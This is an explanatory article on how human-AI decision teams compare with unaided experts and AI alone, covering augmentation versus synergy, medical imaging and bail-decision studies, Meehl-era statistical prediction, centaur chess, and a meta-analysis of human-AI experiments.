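# Human-AI teams versus expert humans in high-stakes decisions

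## What is compared when a human-AI team is measured against an expert?

In research on decision-making, a human-AI team is usually one person and one program. The program produces a diagnosis, a risk score or a recommendation, and the person sees it before making the final decision. Hospitals use such pairs to read scans. Some courts give judges a risk score at bail hearings, and some child protection agencies give one to the staff who decide which reports of abuse to investigate. Wrong decisions in these settings can cause serious harm, and specialists are expensive, so an ordinary practitioner with a middling algorithm is an appealing substitute. A middling algorithm is about as accurate as the people doing the job and less accurate than the best specialists.

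Researchers have run more than a hundred experiments on human-AI teams since 2020. Some headlines say that AI improves people's decisions, while others say that people make the AI's decisions worse. Both can be true of the same experiment, because the result depends on whether the team is compared with people working alone or with the AI alone. Most of the experiments also tested systems far weaker than those of late 2026, so a result means little without its date and the AI's accuracy.

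### Five arms and one example

A specialist is a person with advanced training in the exact task, such as a breast radiologist reading mammograms. A non-specialist is anyone else who does that task, including trainees, generalists, nurses and, in some experiments, laypeople. "AI alone" means the system's answers, scored without human changes. A complete study would score five groups, or arms, on the same cases. The accuracy figures below are invented.

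| Arm | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Non-specialist, unaided | 76% |
| Specialist, unaided | 84% |
| AI alone | 88% |
| Non-specialist with AI | 85% |
| Specialist with AI | not tested |

Suppose that, out of 1,000 cases, generalists get 240 wrong on their own and 150 wrong with an AI's help, while specialists get 160 wrong. A hospital could truthfully say that its generalists do better with the AI than its specialists do. But the AI alone gets only 120 wrong, so the generalists would have made 30 fewer errors by accepting all its answers.

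Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, have names for the two standard comparisons. *Augmentation* means that the assisted person does better than the same kind of person unaided: 85 against 76, a gain of nine points. *Synergy* means that the team does better than both the person alone and the AI alone, so the bar is whichever of those two scored higher: 85 against 88, a loss of three. (The average team in the experiments they pooled had augmentation and lacked synergy.) Other researchers call synergy complementarity. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, write it as a condition on error rates:

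$$L_{\text{team}} < \min\{L_{\text{human}}, L_{\text{AI}}\}$$

In the example the team's error rate is 0.15 and the smaller of the other two is 0.12, so the team fails.

That formula doesn't include the specialist. Whether a generalist with software can stand in for an expert depends on a separate comparison, the team's 85 against the specialist's 84, which this team passes even though it fails the test for synergy. A non-specialist who scores 76% alone and 83% with the help of an algorithm that scores 80% alone has achieved synergy, but still scores well below a specialist at 95%.

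Which comparison matters depends on what the institution could do instead. A rural clinic with no specialist within reach is choosing between a clinician alone, who scores 76, and a clinician using the software, who scores 85. The software's own score of 88 is irrelevant if the law requires a clinician to sign off. Vaccaro and colleagues accept augmentation, or improvement over the human alone, as a sensible measure where legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation. If the software could lawfully decide by itself, the institution has to justify involving the clinician, because the software scores higher alone.

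The comparison leaves out specialists with AI, whose score could change the conclusion again. If they scored 92%, the best use of the software would be to give it to specialists. If they scored 86%, their years of training would put them only one point ahead of generalists with AI, and the AI alone would still outperform all the other groups.

Synergy has its own weaknesses as a standard. It is purely relative, so, as Ferrario and colleagues point out, an unskilled person and a bad algorithm can achieve it by being less bad together, say by scoring 60% jointly where they scored 55% and 58% apart. It also ignores how large the gain is and what resources it takes. A half-point gain that doubles the time spent on each case counts the same as one that halves the errors with no extra resources.

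### Hedges' g, sensitivity and specificity

Experiments score people in different units, so reviewers who pool them convert each gap into Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (roughly, how far individual scores typically lie from the average), with a correction for small samples. If 20 unaided non-specialists average 76% and another 20 with AI average 85%, and the standard deviation in both groups is 12 points, the gap is 9/12, or 0.75 standard deviations. For 40 people, the correction multiplies this by 1 − 3/(4 × 40 − 9), about 0.98, which gives g ≈ 0.74, a medium to large effect by the usual convention. With a standard deviation of 18 points, the same nine-point gain would give g ≈ 0.49. Because g depends on the spread of scores as well as the gain, it is useful for comparing experiments but a poor guide to how many patients a tool would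 help.

Accuracy counts missed cases and false alarms together. *Sensitivity* is the share of true cases the reader catches, and *specificity* is the share of non-cases the reader correctly clears. If 1,000 women come for screening and 10 have cancer, a reader with 80% sensitivity finds 8 of the 10. With 90% specificity, the same reader clears 891 of the 990 women without cancer and calls the other 99 back unnecessarily.

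### The arms that researchers leave out

Hardly any studies include all five arms, and the missing arms differ by field. Researchers in medical imaging mostly test AI alone. *Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography*, a 2026 review, pooled 29 results for AI alone, 7 for unaided readers and only 3 for assisted readers. Sensitivity was 89%, 83% and 88%, respectively. These figures come from different sets of studies, so they are only weak evidence of augmentation without synergy, in which assisted readers outperform unaided readers but not AI alone. *Artificial intelligence in commercial fracture detection products*, a 2024 review, included just seven studies that allowed a comparison of all three.

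Work on generative AI has the opposite gap. Vaccaro and colleagues found that the few studies that measure performance tend to report results for the person alone and the person with AI, but not for the AI alone. In the invented example, researchers would publish the person's 76 and the team's 85 without learning that the AI alone scored 88.

Comparisons of assisted non-specialists with unaided specialists are even rarer. *Software using artificial intelligence for nodule and cancer detection*, a 2024 review, found one such study in lung cancer screening. Radiographers (the staff who operate the scanners) who had never reported on chest CT scans reached 71% sensitivity and 92% specificity when they used AI to look for suspicious nodules. Experienced radiologists without AI reached 91% sensitivity and 97% specificity. The comparison was uneven, because the radiologists' decisions came from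 routine practice and the radiographers' from a laboratory. *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025) describes an arrangement outside the five arms that medical researchers rarely examine, in which a person assists the AI.

*Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) shows how much can go unnoticed when a study lacks an arm. It reanalyzes two studies in which clinicians judged the same chest X-rays or suspected melanomas with and without AI, and which also recorded the model's own prediction. Each judgment was a probability p that the disease was present, scored as 1 − (p − y)², where y is 1 if the disease was present and 0 if not. A clinician who put melanoma at 80% would score 0.96 if it was melanoma and 0.36 if it wasn't.

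Across six settings and 8,723 readings, the assisted clinicians always scored higher than the unaided ones and lower than the model alone. With ordinary AI support on the melanoma cases, they scored 0.084 higher than unaided clinicians and 0.021 lower than the model. The gains on chest X-rays were much smaller, and in two of the four X-ray settings they were too small to distinguish from chance. Without the AI-alone arm, all six results would have seemed to favor keeping the team. Khosravi and Huo also cite a coding benchmark, designed for collaboration, on which the team did better than either alone: the AI solved 0.67% of tasks, people solved 18.89%, and the two together solved 31.11%.

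Arms are missing partly because they cost money. Once a hospital has adopted assisted reading, it sees only what assisted readers decide. To learn what a clinician would have done alone, it has to pay another clinician to read the scan without the AI. Small gaps in performance take many more of these extra readings to confirm than large ones, because the number of cases required in Khosravi and Huo's formula grows with the variance of the estimated gap divided by the square of the gap. If the variance is the same, confirming the one-point lead over the specialist in the invented example takes 81 times as many cases as confirming the nine-point gain over the unaided generalist.

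### Why high stakes make the measuring harder

When one kind of error is much more harmful than the other, the more accurate decision-maker can be the worse one. Suppose two readers judge the same 1,000 scans, of which 100 show disease. Reader A catches 90 of the diseased scans and raises 135 false alarms, while Reader B catches 70 and raises 45. B is right 92.5% of the time and A only 85.5%. But if a missed disease does 20 times the harm of a false alarm, A does 335 units of harm and B does 645. The two do equal harm when a miss is 4.5 times as harmful as a false alarm.

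No dataset shows how much worse one kind of error is than the other. At a bail hearing, this means weighing a crime by someone the judge released against the jailing of someone who would have stayed out of trouble, and people disagree about how to do that. Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that it may be worth keeping a person in the process even when the AI is more accurate on average, if the person prevents rare and very harmful errors. Whether the person does prevent them has to be tested separately, because overall accuracy doesn't show it.

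When a disease is rare, accuracy can be misleading. In the screening example, a reader who cleared every woman without looking would be 99% accurate. Small differences in detection also take very large trials to confirm. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a 2026 review, includes a randomised mammography trial that found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI-supported screening and 5.1 with standard screening. A trial needs nearly 90,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level.

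The comparison also requires knowing the right answer, which may not be available for decades, or ever. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, the psychologist Robyn Dawes (1979) remarked that nobody could judge how well a graduate school had picked its students until at least 20 years after they had finished. An admissions committee doesn't see how the applicants it rejected would have done, and a judge who jails a defendant before trial never learns whether that person would have come back to court. A decision can also help cause the outcome that seems to confirm it. Dawes gives the example of a waiter who expects a poor tip, gives less attentive service and then gets a poor tip.

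*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) offers a partial way around this for courts and similar settings. Researchers randomise which cases come with an AI recommendation, while people still make every final decision. They can then use the results to compare the person alone, the person with AI and the AI alone, even though the AI never decides a case.

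In medicine, the answer counted as correct is often just the opinion of other specialists, which may inflate the scores of anyone who thinks as they do. The fracture studies in the 2026 radiology review checked readers against either an expert consensus or a CT scan, and the results of the study that used CT favoured the radiologist.

### Simple formulas against experts

Psychologists were making these comparisons long before AI was good enough to test. In 1954 Paul Meehl's *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* compared professionals' judgment ("clinical" prediction) with formulas ("statistical" prediction) on questions such as who would break parole or recover from a psychosis. Meehl counted 16 to 20 relevant studies, and in all but one the formula did about as well as the professionals or better, according to a passage reproduced in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical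 Prediction*.

Some of the formulas were very simple. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes a 1928 study of 3,000 Illinois parolees by the sociologist Ernest Burgess. He listed 21 facts about each man, such as his age and previous offences, and counted the favourable and unfavourable ones. When the tally predicted failure, it was right 69% of the time, against 30% and 51% for the two prison psychiatrists whose figures Meehl gives. The psychiatrists did a little better at predicting success (85% and 80%, against 76%), but they had skipped some of the doubtful cases.

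In 1979, Dawes took three facts about students admitted to a psychology department (a test score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of their college), put them on a common scale and added them with equal weights. The sum correlated 0.48 with the faculty's later ratings of the students, where 0 is no relation and 1 is a perfect one. The admissions committee's ratings correlated 0.19 with those later ratings, although that figure comes from only 23 of the 111 students. When Dawes tested weights fitted to the data on new students, the correlation was 0.38, lower than with equal weights.

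His explanation was that experts are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. In the most striking case he cites, expert doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated how severe each case was. Their overall ratings did not predict how long the patients survived, but a regression formula that combined the features they had coded did.

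Critics objected that correlations don't account for some errors being worse than others, which is the problem with readers A and B. Dawes replied that the critics had never specified a weighting of errors under which the experts would win. His reply seems fair as a point about the burden of proof, but it is more convincing for admissions, where a school only needs to rank its applicants, than for diagnosis, where somebody has to choose how many false alarms to accept.

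*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies and reported that formulas were on average about 10% more accurate than professionals, and substantially better in 33% to 47% of studies, depending on the analysis. Grove and Meehl had already summarised the same studies: 64 favoured the formula, 64 were roughly level and 8 favoured the professional. A study counted as favouring one side only if the difference was about as large as 60% correct against 50%. In most of the studies the professionals had more information than the formula, and neither experience nor years of training made much difference.

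So a crude algorithm can rival a specialist, at least where someone has already reduced the case to a few numbers, which is harder to do with a scan. Nearly all of this literature compares the person alone with the formula alone. An exception in Meehl's book is Melton's study, in which 14 counsellors forecast the grades of 543 college freshmen. Counsellors who knew the formula's prediction before making their own tended to be less accurate than the formula, a result of borderline significance. But when the poor forecasters among them could use the formula's table, they did as well as the good ones.

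## Where did the idea come from that amateurs with computers can beat experts?

The idea that amateurs with computers can beat experts comes from chess, mainly from one online tournament in June 2005 in which the experts also had computers.

Garry Kasparov, the world champion who lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, had already tried pairing people with chess programs. In León, Spain, in 1998, he played Veselin Topalov in a match where each man had a PC running a chess program, or engine. They drew 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) explained the draw by saying that the machine had cancelled his advantage in calculating tactics.

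The 2005 event, on the site Playchess, was called "freestyle" because entrants could use any mix of people and programs. Chess players call a human-engine team a centaur. The field included grandmasters with computers and two Hydra machines, purpose-built for chess, with 16 and 32 processors. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reported that both Hydras went out before the quarter-finals. With four entrants left, ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) tentatively concluded that the strongest player in the world was a grandmaster with a computer.

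Four days later a team called ZackS won the final 2.5–1.5 against the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov and a partner rated above 2600. ZackS turned out to be Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two amateurs from New Hampshire rated 1685 and 1381. Under the chess rating system, a player rated 200 points above an opponent is expected to score about 76%, and one rated 1,000 points above is expected to score about 99.7%. According to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005), some of the grandmasters in the event were about 1,000 points stronger than the winners. Many people suspected Kasparov of secretly helping the pair, which he denied.

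### What the amateurs did

Stephen and Cramton (2005) described their method in *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth*. They had three ordinary PCs, mostly running the engines Shredder 8 and Fritz 8, and an hour per game plus 15 seconds a move. At each turn they listed usually three moves or fewer, drawn from their own experience or from what the engines agreed on. They split these moves between themselves and explored each in depth. When either found a strong continuation, they looked at it together and compared the engines' evaluations.

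They also knew which kinds of position each engine tended to misjudge. Engines of that period searched a limited number of moves ahead and could miss what came just after. A person can get round this by entering the next few moves by hand, so that the search starts from a later position. Nickel (2014) gives a later example in *The Freestyle Battle 2014*. Stockfish needed three minutes to find a winning move, but when somebody entered that move and the obvious replies, it took half a minute to find the rook sacrifice that made the move work.

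Preparation mattered at least as much. The first two games of the final were draws, and for the third the amateurs switched to an opening that Stephen had tested in hundreds of games against engines. After sixteen moves, they had more time on their clock than they had started with, while Dobrov had used several minutes. Later they passed over the move that almost every engine ranked first and chose a queen move that made Dobrov's plan more awkward. They won that game and drew the fourth. In an earlier match, however, they nearly lost a complicated position that they had no time to work out.

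Kasparov concluded that a weak human with a machine and a better process was superior to a strong computer alone. He found it more remarkable that this combination was also superior to a strong human with a machine and a worse process.

The "better process" explanation is an inference from who won. Nobody gave the grandmasters the amateurs' method to see if they would do even better with it. One decisive game settled the final, and if two equal sides draw 60% of their games, each has about a 34% chance of winning a four-game match. An open tournament also singles out its best team, whereas a hospital has to care about how its average team performs. Luck can't be the whole explanation, though, since ZackS first got through a qualifier and several rounds, and Cramton later reached the final of the eighth event in the series, as ChessBase reported.

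The popular retelling also leaves out how good the computers were. In 2003 Kasparov only drew his matches against two commercial engines, though these ran on stronger hardware than a home PC. The amateurs had engines that played far better than they did, and long practice in using them. Though they weren't chess specialists, they may have been among the world's leading specialists in freestyle chess.

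### Does chess skill matter once everyone has an engine?

Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage*, tested part of Kasparov's claim by following the same 112 people through three kinds of tournament. In conventional chess, a rating 183 points higher raised a player's chance of winning by about 22 percentage points. In centaur games that advantage almost disappeared. It also disappeared in engine tournaments, where people choose and tune the programs but don't pick the moves, although that estimate comes from only 122 games. Some people were consistently better than others at working with engines, but this skill was unrelated or even negatively related to their ordinary chess skill.

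That supports half of the claim, that a grandmaster's expertise was worth little against a well-run amateur team. It doesn't show that chess knowledge is useless, because the players' average rating was about 1,800, well above a beginner's. It also doesn't show that either kind of team was better than an engine playing alone.

### Regan's comparison with engines alone

The largest body of evidence on that question comes from the computer scientist Kenneth Regan, in *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (2013). He used an engine, Stockfish 4, to analyse games from all eight freestyle events that the same organisers held between 2005 and 2008. He compared 850 freestyle performances with 849 by engines playing without people in the same years, each of at least 100 moves, and ranked them all by three measures.

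When players were ranked by the share of their moves that matched Stockfish's choice, freestyle teams took 8 of the top 10 places, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100. The other two measures used average error, or how much worse the chosen move was than the best one in Stockfish's evaluation. One used the raw figure, and the other adjusted it for how lopsided the position already was, since people make larger errors when they are well ahead or behind. Freestyle teams did slightly worse than the engines on both.

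The error measures are more useful than the matching measures, because matching counts an equally good alternative move as a failure. But they may be a little unfair to the teams. The engine performances that ranked best on error came from a series of matches that allowed two hours for the first 40 moves, while freestyle teams had 60 to 90 minutes for the whole game, plus 15 to 30 seconds a move.

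Using an engine as the judge creates its own bias. In an earlier version of the study, Regan had used Rybka 3, and many of the freestyle teams had played with earlier versions of Rybka, so a team that simply copied its engine would have scored very well. Regan switched to Stockfish 4 because in 2005–2008 only its predecessor, Glaurung, existed. This removes the most obvious problem, but engines still play more like one another than like people. A team that plays whatever several engines agree on, as Stephen and Cramton often did, will probably match another engine more often than a single program would, without necessarily playing better. That could explain why the teams led on matching but not on error, although Regan didn't test it. The judging engine also rarely spent more than 20 seconds on a move, much less than the players did, so it could count a move as an error because the team had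 analyzed it more deeply.

The results of actual games between centaurs and engines don't depend on a judge. In the 2014 event that Nickel directed, centaurs led unaided engines 53.5–42.5 after 18 of the 29 rounds, with 24 wins, 59 draws and 13 losses. They had 56% of the points, a lead just too small to rule out chance at the usual 5% level. The centaurs also had White, and so the first move, in 54 of the 96 games. They scored 65% with White and 44% with Black, which would average about 54% if the colours were evenly split. Against one private engine on very powerful hardware they broke even, with 4 wins, 4 losses and 22 draws.

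These results suggest that the best-organised teams had a small advantage over engines alone in the 2000s, and that by 2014 it was smaller and harder to detect. Amateurs had become less prominent before then. The team that won the second event relied on the Hydra machine, according to ChessBase's *Zor-Champ wins Freestyle Tournament* (2006). Vasik Rajlich, who wrote Rybka, won the sixth with his wife, an International Master. *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) reports that a 32-processor computer that had won the qualifier on its own finished sixth in that event.

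### How a weaker partner can help a stronger one

In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025) built a simplified team to study why a person might add anything to a chess engine that plays better. The team paired Maia, a program trained to imitate human players at about a 1900 rating, with Leela, which learned only by playing against itself. When the two proposed the same move, the team played it. When they disagreed, a third program, the manager, chose between their moves.

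Each team played 1,000 games against Stockfish, scoring one point for a win and half a point for a draw. In the main experiment, Maia and Leela were about equally strong, and only the manager changed.

| Who chose the move | Average score per game |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.352 |
| Maia alone | 0.400 |
| Strong engine as manager, shallow search | 0.478 |
| Strong engine as manager, best result at any depth | 0.501 |
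| Manager trained on game results | 0.544 |
| Oracle | 0.799 |

Choosing at random gave the team a score between those of its two members, so variety alone did not help. Every other manager achieved synergy. The strong engine would have scored 0.942 playing the games itself at its deepest setting, but as a manager it gained little from searching deeper. Shoresh and Loewenstein attribute this to the engine evaluating each move as if it would play the rest of the game itself. A move that is excellent for an expert can be poor for a team that won't find the follow-up.

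The trained manager did better with less chess knowledge. It saw only the position, not the two proposed moves, and learned from the results of earlier games which partner to trust in which kinds of position. The oracle could simulate both partners and the opponent before choosing, which no real team can do. Its score roughly shows how much the right choices could improve results.

Shoresh and Loewenstein then replaced Leela with stronger and stronger versions while Maia stayed the same. Both the strong engine and the trained manager still beat Leela alone at the first step up, but neither did at the next two. The oracle still made large gains, though it rarely chose Maia's move. Maia was right in a few positions that decided games, but the practical managers couldn't identify those positions.

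This gets harder as the gap between the partners widens. In an invented example, the partners disagree 100 times and the stronger one is right 90 times. A manager spots 8 of the 10 cases where the weaker partner is right, but wrongly sides with the weaker partner in 12 of the other 90. The team gets 86 right, four fewer than if it had always followed the stronger partner. If the stronger partner is right only 55 times, a manager with the same skill gets about 84 right, a gain of 29. Relative skill also matters in the pooled experiments outside chess.

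An obvious limitation of the model is that no people took part. Maia imitates human moves, but it can't investigate a position, argue with a teammate or prepare an opening, the things Stephen and Cramton credited for their win.

### Correspondence chess and the end of the human advantage

Correspondence chess players have days to think about each move, and their international federation lets them use engines. If human judgment still added much to a modern engine, it should produce wins here. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship, describes in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023) how he used to find wins that engines missed. In one earlier game, the engines of the day favoured a line that left him a pawn ahead in a drawn ending. He found a different move that led to a won ending too many moves ahead for the engines to detect. When he won the world title, he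 had only two wins, one of them because of an opponent's clerical error.

Newspapers reported 119 draws in the 136 games of that final, which makes the final sound more competitive than it was. *080. Stockfish vs. Stockfish* (2023), a blog post by a correspondence player, excludes the games of a competitor who withdrew and one resignation in a level position. That leaves 119 games, only three of them decisive, and two of those three were decided by one-move blunders.

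The next final had 126 draws and 10 wins, and all 10 wins were the result of one player dying during the event. Ten people shared the title, according to *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025). The 34th final began in December 2024. By August 2026, 54% of its games had finished, and Tani's 2026 report lists all of them as draws.

The draws show that human skill no longer separates one assisted player from another, but they don't directly compare centaurs with engines alone, since everyone in these events can use an engine. The blogger, an experienced player rated about 2200, expects to have virtually no chance of beating a 1200-rated opponent who sticks to sound openings and moves that Stockfish approves. That amateur can now draw with an expert by deferring to the machine, which is nearly the opposite of what Stephen and Cramton did. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in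 *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning*, point out that when an engine is far stronger than the person using it, the person has few chances to improve its move and many to spoil it. They think people can still help by choosing and setting up the tools.

Programs have also started to take over some of that work. In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) trained versions of DeepMind's AlphaZero to play in different styles and had a program choose among them. The group was 50 rating points stronger than the original AlphaZero, enough to score about 57% against it, and solved more of the puzzles that people can work out but engines find hard. The economist Tyler Cowen notes in a Marginal Revolution post, *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024), that deciding which engine to trust used to be the human's main job in a centaur team.

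### From chess to medicine and law

One of the best reasons to keep a person involved in a decision is that they may have information that the computer lacks. This reason doesn't apply to chess, where the players and the engine all have access to everything relevant to the game. But a doctor may notice that a patient is struggling for breath or ask about a symptom that isn't in the record, and a judge may hear testimony that no risk score includes. People could therefore remain useful in a clinic or a courtroom long after they have stopped being useful in correspondence chess, if they have such information and use it well.

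In other respects chess is much easier for human-AI teams. The rules never change and every game has an exact score, so Stephen could test an opening hundreds of times and learn quickly where the engines went wrong. A caseworker may wait years to find out whether a decision was right, or never find out. Even the trained manager in Shoresh and Loewenstein's model learned by playing out each disagreement first with Maia's move and then with Leela's, but a hospital can't go back and give the same patient a different treatment.

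## What do the pooled studies show?

Outside chess, much of what researchers know about the average human-AI team comes from a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which statistically pooled the results of separate experiments. They started with 5,126 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. To qualify, a paper had to describe an original, peer-reviewed experiment and give scores for the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. The 74 papers that qualified described 106 experiments. Many of these experiments tested several versions of a tool or scored performance in several ways, so there were 370 results in total.

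Several results from one experiment aren't independent evidence, because the researchers may have compared every version of the tool with the same group of unaided people. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore used a three-level model, which separates chance variation among participants, real differences between results within an experiment, and differences between experiments. In this model, an experiment with ten results counts for much less than ten separate experiments would.

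On average, teams outperformed the unaided person, which is augmentation, by a Hedges' g of 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). They did not achieve synergy, because they scored 0.23 below whichever of the person and the AI did better alone (−0.39 to −0.07). If scores have a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, the average team scored about eight points above the person and three points below the better of the two. Teams were much closer to the better of the two than to the worse, which they outperformed by 1.14. The shortfall does not depend on any single study. When Vaccaro and colleagues left out each result, experiment or paper in turn, the estimate for synergy stayed between −0.28 and −0.19.

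### Who was better alone

Vaccaro and colleagues found the strongest pattern when they sorted the results by whether the person or the AI had scored higher alone. In the 121 results where the person had scored higher, the team beat the person by 0.46 (0.28 to 0.65). In the other 249, where the AI had scored higher, the team fell short of the AI by 0.54 (0.37 to 0.71) but still beat the unaided person by 0.74. So people gained most from the AI in the experiments where, on average, they would have gained even more by accepting all its answers.

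Teams that averaged the person's answer and the AI's could never beat the better of the two. In the experiments where people were ahead, they must have accepted more of the AI's good answers than its bad ones.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a 2023 experiment by Ángel Cabrera, Adam Perer and Jason Hong, which kept the interface, participant pool and AI accuracy the same across different tasks.

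| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

On the hotel reviews, people working alone did only slightly better than chance. Help from the AI raised their score by 14 points, but they wrongly overruled it often enough that they still scored four points lower than the AI alone. On the birds, the AI was less accurate than the people, but its help cut their error rate from 19% to 10%.

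Vaccaro and colleagues suggest, as an explanation, that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. That would matter a lot, since people made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems they reviewed. But this is a hypothesis, and identifying birds and detecting fake reviews differ in more than people's average skill. People can often see from a photograph that the AI has named the wrong bird, whereas a well-written fake review may give no sign that the AI has misjudged it. If it matters whether people can see the AI's mistakes, a doctor who is less accurate than an AI overall could still improve on it where its errors are obvious to a doctor. We can't tell whether that is the case from the average scores of the doctor and the AI.

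The asymmetry also led Vaccaro and colleagues to change a term. An earlier draft called an improvement over the person alone "weak synergy". One reviewer, quoted in *Peer Review Information*, Nature Human Behaviour's published file of comments and replies, objected that a strong AI helping a weak decision-maker isn't synergy, because only one side benefits, and that Google and Word help people in the same way. They agreed and renamed it "augmentation".

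### Decisions, creation and the year of the experiment

In decision tasks, where people choose between options or give a number, the team did worse than its better member by 0.27 (0.10 to 0.44). In creation tasks, such as writing text or code, the team did better than its better member by 0.19 (−0.09 to 0.48), but with only 34 results, this gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Synergy was also worse in the earlier years than in the later ones.

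Vaccaro and colleagues think that creation tasks suit teams because they mix parts that need human insight with routine parts that an AI can fill in. They think the improvement over time may show that researchers were getting better at designing teams. Their supplementary figures suggest a simpler explanation for much of both patterns, which is how well the AI performed relative to the person. The figures list the team's advantage over the person and over the AI separately, and subtracting the advantage over the AI from the advantage over the person shows roughly how far ahead of the person the AI was.

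| Results | Team against its better member | Team against person | Team against AI | AI's rough lead over person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tasks | −0.27 | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.43 |
| Creation tasks | 0.19 | 0.52 | 1.07 | −0.55 |
| Published 2020 | −0.56 | 0.64 | −0.21 | 0.85 |
| Published 2021 | −0.47 | 0.60 | −0.11 | 0.71 |
| Published 2022 | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.82 | −0.24 |
| Published 2023 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.14 |

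The last column is approximate, because each average comes from its own model and the spread of scores varies between comparisons. Still, the teams did worst in the groups where the AI had a large lead, and better where the two were close or people were ahead. In the creation tasks, the AI was well behind people. Vaccaro and colleagues tested each characteristic in a separate regression, so they didn't check whether the type of task still mattered when the partners were equally matched.

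If relative skill explains the advantage of creation tasks, that advantage may not last. The experiments on those tasks used AI systems from mid-2023 or earlier, and a team that gained because the AI was the weaker writer would lose that advantage with a model that writes better than the person. Some of the apparent progress after 2021 may also have come from testing weaker AI against stronger people.

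Many high-stakes decisions have only two options, such as whether to release a defendant or investigate a report. On two-option tasks, teams averaged 0.53 below their better member. They averaged 1.08 below when they judged numbers and 0.07 above, which is close to zero, when they judged images. These figures are less discouraging for radiology than for risk scores, although here too the AI's lead over the person was much larger in the numerical tasks.

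### How much weight the average can bear

The results vary widely. Vaccaro and colleagues report an I² of 97.7% for synergy, meaning that nearly all the variation comes from real differences between results rather than from chance in who took part. In their model, the standard deviation of the true effects is about 1.1. If those effects follow a bell curve around their average of −0.23, 95% of them lie between about −2.4 and 1.9, and about 42% are positive. The observed share is similar. The team outperformed both of its members in 140 (44%) of the 315 results for decision tasks scored by accuracy. A hospital can't tell from the average whether its own team would do the same.

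The figure for augmentation, which compares human-AI teams with people alone, is probably too high. When journals prefer positive findings, small studies tend to be published only if they show large effects, and Vaccaro and colleagues found that pattern in the augmentation data. They didn't correct for it, partly because the available corrections can lower an estimate too much. They found no such pattern for synergy.

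The synergy figure is also slightly biased against the teams. It compares them with the higher of two measured scores, the unaided people's or the AI's. When the two are close, chance helps decide which is higher, so this baseline tends to be a little too high. If 50 unaided people and an AI are actually equally accurate, the baseline is too high by about 0.06 standard deviations on average, too little to explain the −0.23.

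A reviewer of the first submission, which covered only 25 papers, raised a more serious objection. According to Nature Human Behaviour, the reviewer argued that institutions keep people involved in bail decisions and radiology because they worry about rare, serious errors, which a comparison of average performance doesn't capture. Vaccaro and colleagues accepted the point, and their remarks on rare errors and on augmentation as a standard are partly a response to it. But they didn't rescore the experiments to weight errors by severity, and augmentation relies on the same average scores as synergy, with a lower threshold.

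The participants included doctors, students and crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between experts and non-experts in how much working with AI helped or hurt their performance. This doesn't show that non-experts with AI can replace experts, because they compared each group only with its own unaided baseline.

In nearly all the experiments, the person and the AI judged the same case. Only three experiments divided the work between them in advance, and these produced four results with an average synergy of 0.22 (−0.42 to 0.87). In one, physical therapists corrected the features that an AI used to assess patients' movements, and the AI then made the assessment. Together they were 93% accurate, compared with 75% for the therapists alone and 87% for the AI alone. In another, people edited summaries that an AI had drafted, and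 the edited summaries were slightly worse than those people wrote alone. Three experiments are too few to show whether dividing the work is generally better.

### Did the participants have a chance to learn?

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that the experiments made teams look worse than they need to be. They checked whether participants in each of the 74 studies had a chance to learn how to use the AI. The typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice, and didn't tell participants the correct answer after each case. All 370 results came from laboratory or online experiments. The amateurs who won the 2005 freestyle chess tournament, by contrast, had tested a single opening in hundreds of games.

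Only 10 of the 74 studies gave outcome feedback, but they supplied 98 of the 370 results. Berger and colleagues compared the results with and without feedback, then repeated the comparison among results where the AI explained its answers.

| Results | Number | Synergy (g) | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
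| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

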